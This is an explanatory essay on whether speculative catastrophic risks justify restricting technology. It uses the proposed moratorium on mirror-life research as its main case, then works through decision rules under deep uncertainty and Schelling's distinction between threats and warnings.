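# Speculative Catastrophic Risks and Vague Threats as Grounds for Restricting Technology

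## What the dispute is about

Governments, scientists and campaigners sometimes ask the public to accept limits on a technology in order to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of such a catastrophe from past cases, so the argument for the limits rests on an account of how it could happen, expert judgement and the size of the possible loss. Supporters call this precaution. Critics reply that the same reasoning would justify almost any restriction, and that people may give up real benefits for protection against an imaginary danger.

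Mirror life is a current example. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called on the world not to build mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would build them from the opposite forms.

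Adamala, Agashe and colleagues gave the warning in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. Immune systems detect microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and reversed molecules fit badly. Immune cells normally cut up an invader's proteins and display the fragments, but experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly leak through small breaks in the skin and gut, where a healthy immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply there. Outside the body, they could live on nutrients that have no handedness, as *E. coli* can, and the viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect them. Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" that mirror bacteria would spread across many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

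They therefore want a ban on research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium, and they want funders to refuse to support it. They would also stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and they suggest monitoring purchases of some of the chemical ingredients. Work on individual mirror molecules, some of which may become drugs, would continue. The ban would stand unless "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger. They estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away; Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, put it at ten to 30 years.

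The request has had an effect. Two of the 38, writing for Think Global Health in 2025, reported that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. By then, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a similar appeal.

### The objection and the reply

Ting Zhu runs a laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou that builds mirror-image molecules, so restrictions on this research would affect his own work. In a comment for *Nature*, Zhu (2025) grants that a ban on making dangerous organisms "should be uncontroversial", but he objects to the timing and reach of the proposed restrictions. He argues that if a danger this remote justifies a moratorium on basic research, then chemistry, physics, computer science and the rest of biotechnology need precautionary rules too.

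If someone describes a catastrophe so large that no ordinary benefit could outweigh it, and nobody can show that it is impossible, any restriction they propose looks justified, because the reasoning doesn't depend on what the restriction is or what people would lose by it. If the disaster doesn't happen, the speaker can credit the restriction if it was adopted, or say the disaster is still coming if it wasn't. A claim that fits every outcome is unfalsifiable, and a public that accepts one such claim has no principled way to refuse the next, including a claim from someone who wants the restriction for other reasons. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) lists protectionism among the standard criticisms of precaution, along with distorted priorities and stifled innovation.

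Zhu adds that it would have been premature to ban alternating current long before cities had electricity, or molecular cloning long before it yielded insulin. This comparison is less persuasive than it sounds, because he picked two technologies that turned out well. He is more persuasive about what restrictions would hold back now. Dozens of mirror-image molecules are already in development as drug candidates, and a mirror-image ribosome (the cell's machine for making proteins) would probably speed up the search for more.

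The reply is that the harm could be irreversible. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research institute RAND, that the first successful experiment might also be the moment at which containment becomes impossible. If so, waiting for proof of the danger would mean waiting until it was too late to contain it. Their argument is about what follows if the danger is real, and the study is not an independent check on whether it is. They start from the scientists' assessment of the danger, and Matthew Nicotra, who co-wrote the study, also signed the *Science* article.

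The philosopher Rupert Read argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that ignorance strengthens the case for acting, because a poorly understood system leaves more room for a devastating worst case. If the models are unreliable, things may turn out much better than expected or much worse. He confines the argument to choices where the possible benefit is fairly small and the possible harm is open-ended. Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria fit this description, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. Zhu thinks the possibilities "good and bad" are endless, and on his view ignorance hides lost benefits as well as harms.

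One objection to precaution is that any wild fear would then be grounds for restricting a technology. Read answers that precaution applies only to threats with some grounds behind them, and that telling credible threats from mad ones takes judgement because no formula exists for it. He is probably right that there is no formula, but his answer settles little, because this judgement is precisely what the two sides in a live dispute disagree about. It helps more to ask whether the feared mechanism breaks into steps that can be checked separately. The feared mechanism for mirror life does so fairly well. One step is the immune response, and Zhu himself points out that a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger response than isolated mirror proteins have, because the sugar chains called glycans have less uniform handedness in known life than proteins do. Laboratories can study how mirror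 molecules interact with the immune system without building a mirror bacterium, and Adamala and colleagues recommend such studies.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether there will be a usable warning. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to synthesise one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and no one has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. Zhu proposes treating the assembly of an ordinary cell as a checkpoint, after which governments would still have time to legislate. Kalra and colleagues answer that reliable early warning signs are few. Adamala and colleagues describe a second route, in which engineers convert a natural bacterium into a mirror one in stages. Zhu finds too little evidence that this would work, but if it does, a mirror bacterium might be made without anyone reaching his checkpoint first.

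### Risk, deep uncertainty and speculative risk

People on both sides use "risk" to mean several different things. In the strict sense, a risk is a possible harm whose probability someone can estimate from data or a tested theory. Read gives casino odds as an example, but he considers such calculable cases extremely rare in human affairs. Deep uncertainty means that either nobody can defend any probability or nobody can list all the possible outcomes. A speculative risk is a harm that no one has ever observed but for which someone has described a mechanism. Most speculative risks involve deep uncertainty, but a few do not, because a well-tested theory can sometimes provide a probability for an event that has never occurred.

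Mirror life is a speculative risk under deep uncertainty. The span of ten to 30 years is a guess about when the technology might arrive, not about how likely a mirror bacterium would be to cause a catastrophe. Adamala and colleagues give no figure for that likelihood, and they call their own analysis "necessarily uncertain".

The definition of deep uncertainty covers two conditions that are worth keeping apart. In one, people know what they fear and cannot say how probable it is. In the other, the outcome has not occurred to them. The geneticist George Church passed from the second condition to the first. When *WIRED* asked him about mirror pathogens in 2010, he at first replied that they could not infect us, as the essay *biological risk from the mirror world* recounts. Church and Ed Regis also wrote a book, *Regenesis*, that presented mirror life as a safely sealed-off system for experiments,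 according to Lean, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. The property that made it look safe, its failure to interact with other life, is the one that now alarms people. Church is among the 38. (Others had seen trouble earlier; Zhu notes that researchers have discussed the risks for more than 30 years.)

Once somebody has named an outcome, others can challenge the proposed mechanism, test parts of it and draft a restriction that addresses it. They can then argue over which of several rival decision rules to apply when no probability is available. The possibility of an outcome that nobody has imagined doesn't support any particular restriction. At most it supports general habits, such as Read's advice to introduce new substances slowly and on a small scale. A speaker who moves from "we cannot say how likely this is" to "who knows what else might happen"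 has switched from a named outcome to an unimagined one, and usually no longer has an argument for the specific restriction.

### Who has to prove what

Lawmakers and campaigners deal with missing proof through the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules. Under the weak form, lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection, while under the strong form, uncertainty about harm is enough to justify restricting a technology.

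Governments adopted a weak version in 1992, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not treat missing scientific proof as an excuse to put off "cost-effective measures" that would protect the environment. A declaration ministers made at Bergen two years earlier, which Read quotes, has nearly the same sentence without the word "cost-effective". Adding that word lets a government accept the warning and still decline a measure that costs too much.

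Principle 15 does not mention the burden of proof. Under its wording, anyone who wants a restriction must still identify a threat of serious or irreversible damage and a cost-effective measure to prevent it. The principle only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone such measures.

Many environmental campaigners thought this left the public in a weak position. A handbook by supporters of precaution, found among the documents of California's environmental protection agency (CalEPA 2016), objects that the public has typically had to prove danger while risky activities counted as "innocent until proven guilty". The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, from a meeting in January 1998, instead places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It calls for precautions when an activity raises "threats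 of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible and sets no test of cost, though it does call for an open and democratic process that examines the full range of alternatives. The European Commission later set its own conditions for using the precautionary principle.

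The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) would require proponents to prove "the harmlessness of the activity". A version of this burden is routine in medicine. As AEI notes, drug developers must show that a product meets acceptable safety standards before they may sell it. A drug company can run trials, but a scientist who wanted to prove a mirror bacterium harmless by direct trial would first have to make one, which is the act under dispute. Unless regulators accept indirect evidence, such a burden amounts to a permanent ban.

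The December 2024 demand is the strong type because it would forbid the work until someone shows that the work is safe. Lean and colleagues think it "goes beyond standard precautionary governance" because it would restrict research before the dangerous capability exists.

### Is the danger credible, and is the bargain good?

Arguments about precaution tend to conflate two questions: whether the danger is credible, and whether the promised protection is worth what the public would give up for it (money, freedom, the benefits of a technology). Answering one does not answer the other. Zhu, for example, accepts that some mirror organisms could be harmful but still rejects the trade-off. Evidence alone may not settle such disagreements. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by former members of a US biosecurity advisory board, treats risk and benefit as partly questions of value, on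 which informed people of good will often disagree.

| | The bargain is good | The bargain is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is credible** | Accept the limit and keep it under review. | Take the danger seriously and renegotiate: a narrower, cheaper or later limit, or a different one. |
| **The danger is not credible** | The limit may be worth having for some other reason. Its supporters should argue for it on that ground. | Refuse. |

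Public argument tends to miss the top right and bottom left cells. Supporters of a limit often assume that proving the danger credible also settles the terms. Opponents who dislike the terms feel pressure to deny the danger, although they could concede it and negotiate. Negotiation over mirror life has barely begun. The two scientists writing for Think Global Health admit that it is unclear what rules on mirror genomes and proteins would look like or how anyone would enforce them, and how much drug research would suffer depends on the answer.

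Five questions make it possible to compare one case with another:

1. What did people fear, and by what mechanism?
2. What did anyone know at the time?
3. What did the speakers demand, and who paid or gained?
4. What evidence could have changed the decision?
5. What happened?

The third question needs care because people on both sides usually have interests at stake. Ornes reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that in 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research, including work on mirror life, by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt later signed the warning, and a suspicious reader could take the funding as a sign of bias. But Kate Adamala, the article's first author, had worked toward mirror cells herself, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*,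 and most of the 38 signatories say they began as sceptics. Zhu has a laboratory to protect. None of these facts shows whether an immune system would detect a mirror bacterium.

The fourth question is whether a restriction is an open-ended prohibition or a staged constraint, which loosens or tightens as specified evidence comes in. Adamala and colleagues say what kind of finding would change their minds, but not how much of it would be enough. Zhu names an event, the first self-replicating cell built from parts, but does not say what governments should do when it happens.

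## Choosing when probabilities are unknown

Suppose a government has to decide about a new technology that is either harmless or harmful, and nobody can justify an estimate of the probability that it is harmful. The government can permit the technology, ban it, or stage it, which means allowing limited, supervised use and expanding it only as good results come in. The values below are invented, in arbitrary units that combine lives, money, freedom and anything else the public cares about.

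| | Technology harmless | Technology harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Permit** | +100 | −1,000 |
| **Stage** | +80 | −60 |
| **Ban** | 0 | 0 |

Staging loses a fifth of the benefit because it is slow. But it limits the damage to 60, assuming supervisors notice the harm before use has spread.

### Three rules, three answers

The usual way to compare the options is by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability of harm, Permit is worth 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p. Stage is worth 80 − 140p, and Ban is worth 0 whatever p is. Permit is therefore best when p is below about 2.1%, Stage from there up to about 57%, and Ban above that.

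A government can sometimes use the 2.1% threshold without agreeing on a figure for p. Officials who guess 5% and 50% should both choose Stage, because both guesses are above the threshold. But the threshold doesn't settle the choice when honest guesses fall on both sides of it, as they easily could for a harm that nobody has observed.

Under maximin, which doesn't use probabilities, the government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −1,000 for Permit, −60 for Stage and 0 for Ban, so the government would choose Ban. It would still choose Ban if the harmless technology were worth a million units, because only the worst case counts. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of a heart drug that has passed its trials and will probably save thousands of lives, but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term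 danger that the trials missed. A regulator who followed maximin would have to reject the drug.

Minimax regret also requires no probabilities, but it takes account of lost benefits. An option's regret is the gap between what it yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. If the technology is harmless, the regret is 0 for Permit, 20 for Stage and 100 for Ban. If it is harmful, the regret is 1,000 for Permit, 60 for Stage and 0 for Ban. Stage is the minimax regret choice because its largest regret is 60, compared with 100 for Ban and 1,000 for Permit.

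Scholars disagree about which of these rules counts as precautionary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that is dying for unclear reasons. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and in every case it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals. The worst outcome is −17 if the lake is treated and −12 if it is left alone, so maximin favours leaving it alone. The largest regret is 5 for treating it and 7 for leaving it alone, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson favours maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding worst cases. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

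The invented numbers favour Stage, the middle option. Without it, Ban is the choice under minimax regret, and Permit has the higher expected value up to a harm probability of about 9%. The result also depends heavily on Stage's value of −60 when the technology is harmful. If containment could fail at the first successful experiment, as the RAND researchers fear for mirror life, that value becomes −1,000. Stage is then never better than Permit, and Ban is the choice under minimax regret. Two people who agree on the decision rule can therefore reach opposite conclusions if only one of them thinks supervisors would catch the harm in time.

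### When the ban could be the disaster

A third possibility is that the technology is harmless and a plague arrives that only this technology could have stopped. Permit yields +100 and Stage yields +80, as before, but Ban yields −1,000. The worst outcome under Ban is now as bad as the worst under Permit, and the maximin choice is Stage.

Describing the plague was enough to change the answer, even though nobody has offered any evidence for it. The plague has far less effect on expected value. A one-in-a-million probability would lower Ban's expected value by a thousandth of a unit. Stage is the choice under minimax regret with or without the plague, although the plague raises Ban's largest regret from 100 to 1,100.

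In a fourth story, the supervised trials might themselves release the harm, so Stage could also end in −1,000. All three options then have the same worst case, and maximin gives no basis for choosing among them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes essentially this objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), rejecting it "because it leads in no direction at all". He argues that every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids every step. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* contains the same objection. It applies to real cases. Research on new pathogens might help to stop the next pandemic or might start it, as Phillips-Robins points out, and missile defence might make a nuclear war less deadly or set off an escalation.

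Read answers that, on the paralysing reading, a cautious person would never leave the house for fear of traffic, but staying in forever is also dangerous, and lack of exercise is one of the dangers. Sensible people ask what is cautious on balance. That is true, and it shows that the paralysing reading is a caricature. But the strong form, taken literally, doesn't tell anyone how to weigh dangers against each other, and here too Read leaves this to judgement.

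Expected value has its own version of the problem, because it justifies ignoring an unlikely disaster only if the disaster is not too large. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for a magical reward the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, and the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so by his own rule he should hand over the wallet. In an earlier version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless he gets five dollars.

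The same trick works on the government. If the chance of harm is one in a million, Permit becomes worse than Ban once the loss exceeds about 100 million units. An opponent of the technology can therefore make Ban look better by claiming a larger loss, without showing that the harm is more likely.

Phillips-Robins replies that a claim should become less believable as it becomes more extravagant. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may well be right, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. On some models of how people should revise their beliefs, the probability falls so fast that a larger promise has a lower expected value. He also warns against ignoring small probabilities. Replacing a policy that is certain to save one life with one that is very slightly less certain but saves a million looks like an improvement. Each further swap of the same kind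 also looks like an improvement, even though repeated swaps eventually make the chance of saving anyone minute. A person who objects to the final policy has to say which swap was the mistake.

His reply works well against the mugger, who gives no mechanism and can make the number as large as he likes. It is weaker against a warning like the one about mirror bacteria, where the size of the loss follows from the proposed biology and so is no sign of trickery. A very low probability estimate is also only as reliable as the reasoning behind it, a difficulty physicists faced when assessing the risk from particle colliders.

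### Gardiner's conditions

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to save maximin by limiting where it applies. He drew on conditions that John Rawls had suggested. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any such knowledge is extremely shaky.
2. The people deciding care fairly little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin secures.
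3. The options that maximin rules out could end in something unacceptable.
4. The outcomes under discussion are realistic.

Buying insurance is Gardiner's everyday example. The buyer gives up a modest sum and avoids an intolerable loss.

The original table, with only two possible states, meets the first condition by assumption. Whether it meets the second depends on what the 100 units represent, since people may care little about losing a slightly better household gadget but will care a lot about losing a cure. The third condition applies to the options that maximin rejects in favour of Ban, which are Permit and Stage. Permit's possible loss of 1,000 may well be unacceptable, but Stage's possible loss of 60 probably isn't, given its possible gain of 80. Gardiner's conditions therefore give a government grounds to rule out Permit but not to prefer Ban to Stage, which is a more sensible result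 than maximin produces by itself.

The plague story has to meet the fourth condition. If no one can say why a plague is coming or why only this technology would stop it, the story isn't realistic and the government can leave it out. If someone does supply good grounds, Ban no longer secures an acceptable minimum, and the case for using maximin fails. The conditions therefore stop people from changing the answer with a purely invented story, but this depends almost entirely on what counts as "realistic".

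Other writers have proposed similar filters. Hopster notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls his the "anti-paranoia requirement". Phillips-Robins objects that any such filter reintroduces probabilities. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be tolerable while a 0.001% chance of a laboratory leaking a new pathogen is not, and he sees no way to set the two cut-offs without estimating probabilities. Once a regulator has those estimates, it may as well do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

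According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik addresses this problem by distinguishing whether a threat is plausible from whether it is probable. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, for example because it fits what people already know or resembles something that has happened before. Someone can consider a threat plausible and still think it almost certain not to occur. A regulator can check whether a proposed mechanism fits existing knowledge without estimating its probability, and the mugger's threat would immediately fail that check.

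The answer does not help when both restricting and allowing a technology could plausibly lead to disaster, as with pathogen research. In such cases, Gardiner's third condition rules out the risky options but also undermines the safe one, so a government needs another rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues more broadly that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution. It instead describes several cautious practices in navigation that nobody can rank from weak to strong.

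### What waiting is worth

So far the government has had to choose at once. Suppose instead that it can first pay 10 units for a test that reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, and that the probability of harm is 5%. Without the test, the best choice is Stage, which is worth 73, while Permit is worth 45. With the test, there is a 95% chance that the technology is found harmless, in which case the government permits it and gains 100. Otherwise the government bans it and gets 0. The average is 95, or 85 after paying for the test, which is 12 more than Stage. A test that revealed nothing would leave the government to choose Stage and end up 10 units worse off than without the test.

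A test that either works perfectly or gives no information is worth buying here if its chance of working is above about 45%. If the test always works, buying it is the best choice at any harm probability between 1% and 90%. The 5% figure therefore hardly matters, and people who disagree about whether to permit the technology may still agree on the test. Buying it is also the best choice under minimax regret, because the most the government could regret is the fee. Under maximin, the best choice is still Ban, because the government might pay 10 for the test and then ban the technology anyway.

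The calculation assumes that the test is safe, that nothing bad happens while it runs, and that the fee is the only loss from delay. The last assumption would be false for a possible cure.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a more general argument in 1974 about whether to develop a piece of unspoiled land. Nobody can undo the development, but people who preserve the land can still develop it later. If better information may arrive in the meantime, the chance to use it makes preserving the land more valuable, even to someone who is not averse to risk. The same reasoning applies to the technology. Ban scores 0 in the table because it is treated there as permanent. If the evidence were certain to arrive soon and at no cost, a ban that the government would lift on good evidence of safety would be worth 95 at a 5% harm probability, more than any other option.

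US regulators have had a mild version of this advice for years. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, quotes the 2003 guidance known as Circular A-4, which tells agencies to consider more research before making a rule when uncertainty could change the result. It adds that information is especially valuable before "irreversible or large upfront investments". (Critics of genetically modified crops have made a much stronger claim, that no benefit justifies running a risk of total ruin again and again.)

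A ban can also be hard to undo. Research teams break up, and the law may forbid the experiments that could justify lifting the ban. Such a ban is worth 0. Whether a proposed ban resembles the preserved land or the developed land depends on its terms, above all on which research it leaves legal.

Arrow and Fisher's argument also assumes that information arrives while it is still useful. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, doubted that it usually would. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains his dilemma. At the start, people know too little about a new technology's effects to regulate it well. By the time they know enough, companies and users depend on the technology and resist controls. In the example, a test would probably reveal nothing early on, and by the time it revealed the harm, a ban could no longer bring the loss back to 0.

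Regulation has worked better in practice than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of regulation and finds many successes, mostly where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. For example, a new factory process may be hard to understand, but its smoke contains known chemicals. Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest example of his dilemma, has killed far fewer people than its opponents expected. Engineers could build in several layers of protection, and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the plants.

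These successes were possible only because the damage built gradually and people could stop it, so countries could put millions of dirty cars on the road and clean them up afterwards. A speculative catastrophe typically has a mechanism that nobody has seen before and may be impossible to reverse, so the good record with smoke and exhaust fumes is weak evidence about it. However, the same review finds that society has managed risks from scientific research better than risks from products already on sale. Mirror life has a new mechanism, which makes the record on pollution less relevant, but the danger would start in a few laboratories that depend on funders, which makes the better record on research more relevant.

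### Can a government avoid using probabilities?

Phillips-Robins disagrees with Farber about whether deep uncertainty should change how officials reason. He calls deep uncertainty "an incoherent concept in practical policymaking". People can refuse to bet on whether a technology is dangerous, but a government must have some policy on it, even if that policy is to do nothing. He follows the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that people act as if they had assigned probabilities even when they say they haven't. A government that chooses Permit over Stage is acting as if the chance of harm were below 2.1%, and one that chooses Ban over Stage is acting as if it were above 57%. Since every choice implies some estimate of that chance, Phillips-Robins thinks officials should state their estimate and try to improve it.

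The political theorist Jon Elster doubted that such probability estimates deserve any trust. He wrote that one could get a political scientist to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but questioned whether anyone would act on it. Phillips-Robins answers that rules of thumb such as maximin are subject to the same human biases as bad estimates, and that estimates can at least be corrected.

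Farber starts from a well-known experiment with two urns. One holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the other holds them in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No estimate of the probabilities justifies this, because the second urn would have to be less than half red and also less than half blue. The preference looks irrational in a laboratory, where the subjects know what the urn could contain, but Farber thinks it is often reasonable elsewhere. When two models of the same danger give completely different answers, the most likely explanation is that nobody understands the process, and the truth may lie outside both models.

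Friedman's argument proves less than Phillips-Robins needs. A government that chose Stage by minimax regret did not use a probability, and its choice is consistent with any harm probability between 2.1% and 57%, a range too wide to be much of an estimate. The implied numbers are still a useful check. Officials who want Ban instead of Stage should be ready either to defend a harm probability above 57% or to name and defend the other rule they are using.

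Farber's preferred tool for officials, α-maxmin, takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. The weight on the worst case, α, measures how pessimistic the government chooses to be. With the original table, Permit is worth 100 − 1,100α and Stage is worth 80 − 140α. These are the expected-value formulas with α in place of p, so the cut-offs are again 2.1% and 57%. A critic could fairly say that α is a probability under another name. Farber would reply that experts present a probability as a finding, while α is openly an attitude. He wants elected or appointed officials to choose it in public.

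The method does not protect against invented disasters. Once the plague is on the list, Ban is worth −1,000α and ranks below Stage at every level of pessimism. Farber limits the method to cases plausible enough to consider, so he relies on the same filter as Gardiner.

He also recommends Robust Decision Making, a method from RAND that tests a plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions instead of averaging over them. Analysts look for the conditions under which the plan fails, redesign it and test it again. Applied to Stage, the method would show that the plan does tolerably well across a wide range of harm probabilities but fails badly if supervisors can't catch the harm in time, so officials would know to investigate that assumption first.

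Another possibility is to keep the probabilities and give bad outcomes extra weight. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed this approach for climate policy. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, illustrates it by squaring the probability of the best outcome and giving the remaining weight to worse ones. In the example, a government that did this would move from Permit to Stage at a harm probability of about 1%, and from Stage to Ban at about 35%. It would be more cautious than expected value recommends, but a large enough benefit could still change its mind. Buchak argues that people choosing on behalf of others whose attitude to risk they don't know, such as future generations, should be about as cautious as a reasonable person could be. A later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), argues that this kind of caution supports the precautionary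 principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. Neither argument supplies the probabilities, which the method still needs. (Other theories replace the single probability with lower and upper measures of belief, which matter in the argument over estimates of AI risk.)

Phillips-Robins concedes that expected-value analysis can break down. Scientists have estimated a 5% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is little chance of more than about six degrees. If extreme values are more common than on a bell curve (a "fat tail"), the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1%. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that with a fat enough tail and standard assumptions about how people value consumption, the expected loss becomes infinite, which implies that society should spend almost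 everything it has on prevention. Analysts can avoid this by capping the possible loss, but the result depends heavily on the cap they choose. Phillips-Robins therefore treats the numbers as rough guides and requires officials to make a convincing case in words as well. In practice this brings him close to Farber, but they still disagree about what officials should do when they have no basis for a probability. Phillips-Robins would have them write down a number and explain it, while Farber would have them set out the scenarios and say how pessimistic they have decided to be.

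### Outcomes nobody has listed

Every rule described so far requires a list of possible outcomes. In 2013, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin considered a regulator who understands one option well and knows that the other could have consequences nobody has thought of. They wrote that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will understate the harm from the less familiar option.

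Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, try to make this precise. Ordinary decision theory either includes a state of the world among the possibilities or excludes it. They instead give each state a degree of membership between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully included). Unlike probabilities, these degrees do not have to add up to one, so a government can take one state more seriously without taking the others less seriously. Dominitz and Manski then multiply the payoffs or regrets in each state by its degree of membership before applying the usual decision rules.

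In the example, this reduces the plague story's influence without eliminating it. Suppose the harmless and harmful states both have full membership and the plague has 0.05. Under a weighted maximin, Ban's worst outcome is −50 and Stage's is −60, so the rule picks Ban, as it did before the plague was added. The plague changes the choice only if its membership exceeds 0.06.

Weighted maximin has a serious flaw, which leads Dominitz and Manski to abandon it. Adding 2,000 to every payoff shouldn't affect the choice, but it makes all the payoffs positive. Any state with zero membership then gives every option a score of 0, which becomes each option's worst score. All the options tie because of a state that the government considers impossible. Weighted minimax regret doesn't have this flaw. If the list contains only the harmless and harmful states, and the harmless one has full membership, it picks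 Stage unless the harmful state's membership falls below 0.02, in which case it picks Permit.

For outcomes nobody has thought of, Dominitz and Manski add a catch-all state, "none of the above", with its own degree of membership. Nobody can know the payoffs in that state, but a government might be willing to limit how much they could differ between policies. Suppose the estimated chance of harm is 1%, so that Permit is worth 89 and Stage 78.6, and officials believe any surprise would leave Permit at least 200 units worse than Stage. If the two listed states keep their expected-value weights, a membership of just over 0.05 for the catch-all state is enough to make Stage the better choice, and the precautionary principle then follows from the calculation.

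That result depends on the assumption that surprises hurt Permit more. If some surprises might favour Permit, the method may not be able to rank the two options at all. Grant and Quiggin's argument is conditional on the same assumption. Someone who appeals to unknown dangers therefore has to give a reason for expecting more of them from the technology than from its absence. For mirror bacteria, a supporter of the ban could point out that no ecosystem has ever had to cope with them, whereas people already live in a world without them. Zhu's point that the unknowns also include benefits counts against the ban.

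Dominitz and Manski admit that officials may find it hard to attach any number to "none of the above". They plan to ask real decision-makers whether they can do it.

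## How warnings and threats work in political bargaining

Decision rules such as maximin start from a list of possible dangers. In politics, someone has to persuade the government to put a danger on that list, and that person usually also wants a particular measure adopted. Officials therefore have to judge how far to trust what that person says.

### Threats, warnings and the mixed case

In ordinary usage, a warning is a statement that harm will follow from events the speaker does not claim to control. A threat is a statement that the speaker will cause or allow harm unless someone meets a demand. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) instead distinguishes the two by what the speaker would want to do if the listener refused. Someone who makes a threat says he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes, while someone who gives a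 warning points out something he would have good reason to do. By this test, a landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, and one who says he will shoot is making a threat.

Suppose a company says it will close its laboratory if parliament restricts its product. On Schelling's test, this is a threat only if closing would be against the company's own interest, although in ordinary usage it is a threat either way. If the restriction would make the laboratory unprofitable, the company is giving a truthful warning, and both sides may be better off for it. If closing would cost the company more than complying, parliament should ask what would compel the company to close, because a threat of this kind needs some commitment to make it believable.

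A speaker can also commit himself first and give the warning afterwards. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes union leaders who want $2 an hour and persuade their members that any negotiator who settles for much less is incompetent. The leaders can then truthfully tell management that they could not prevent a strike, although they created the members' expectations themselves. A government department can do something similar by spending its annual budget early and then reporting an urgent shortage, a tactic the economist Arthur Smithies called "coercive deficiency".

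The shortage is real, and refusing the money would do real damage, so checking whether the department is telling the truth misses the problem. It is more useful to ask whether the speaker helped to create the danger, whether he could still reduce it, and whether giving in would let him do it again. Schelling's suggested remedy for the department is to release its money in instalments. (Critics make a related accusation against AI companies that warn about the systems they are building.)

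In some mixed cases, the speaker controls only part of what happens. Schelling's main example is a country that fights a limited war knowing it might grow into a nuclear war that neither side wants. The country chooses to run the risk but can't fully control whether disaster follows. A laboratory that continued hazardous work while warning of a possible accident would be in the same position. Its warning might be accurate, but listeners could fairly ask it to stop the work before asking anyone else to pay for protection.

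People who warn about a danger they helped create are not always being manipulative, since those closest to a technology often understand it best. Kate Adamala, for example, asked for a ban that covers her own earlier work toward mirror cells.

### What a speaker gains and loses by being vague

Someone who says that a technology "could be catastrophic", without giving a date, a mechanism or a size, has not made a prediction that can be proved wrong. Listeners also fill in the missing details with their own worst case. A parent may think of illness, a farmer of ruined crops and a minister of war, and they can all support the same warning without noticing that they fear different things. The differences emerge when someone has to draft a law, because the drafter must specify what to forbid. Vagueness is especially powerful under maximin, which judges each option by its worst possible outcome,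 because the listener who imagines the worst outcome then decides the policy.

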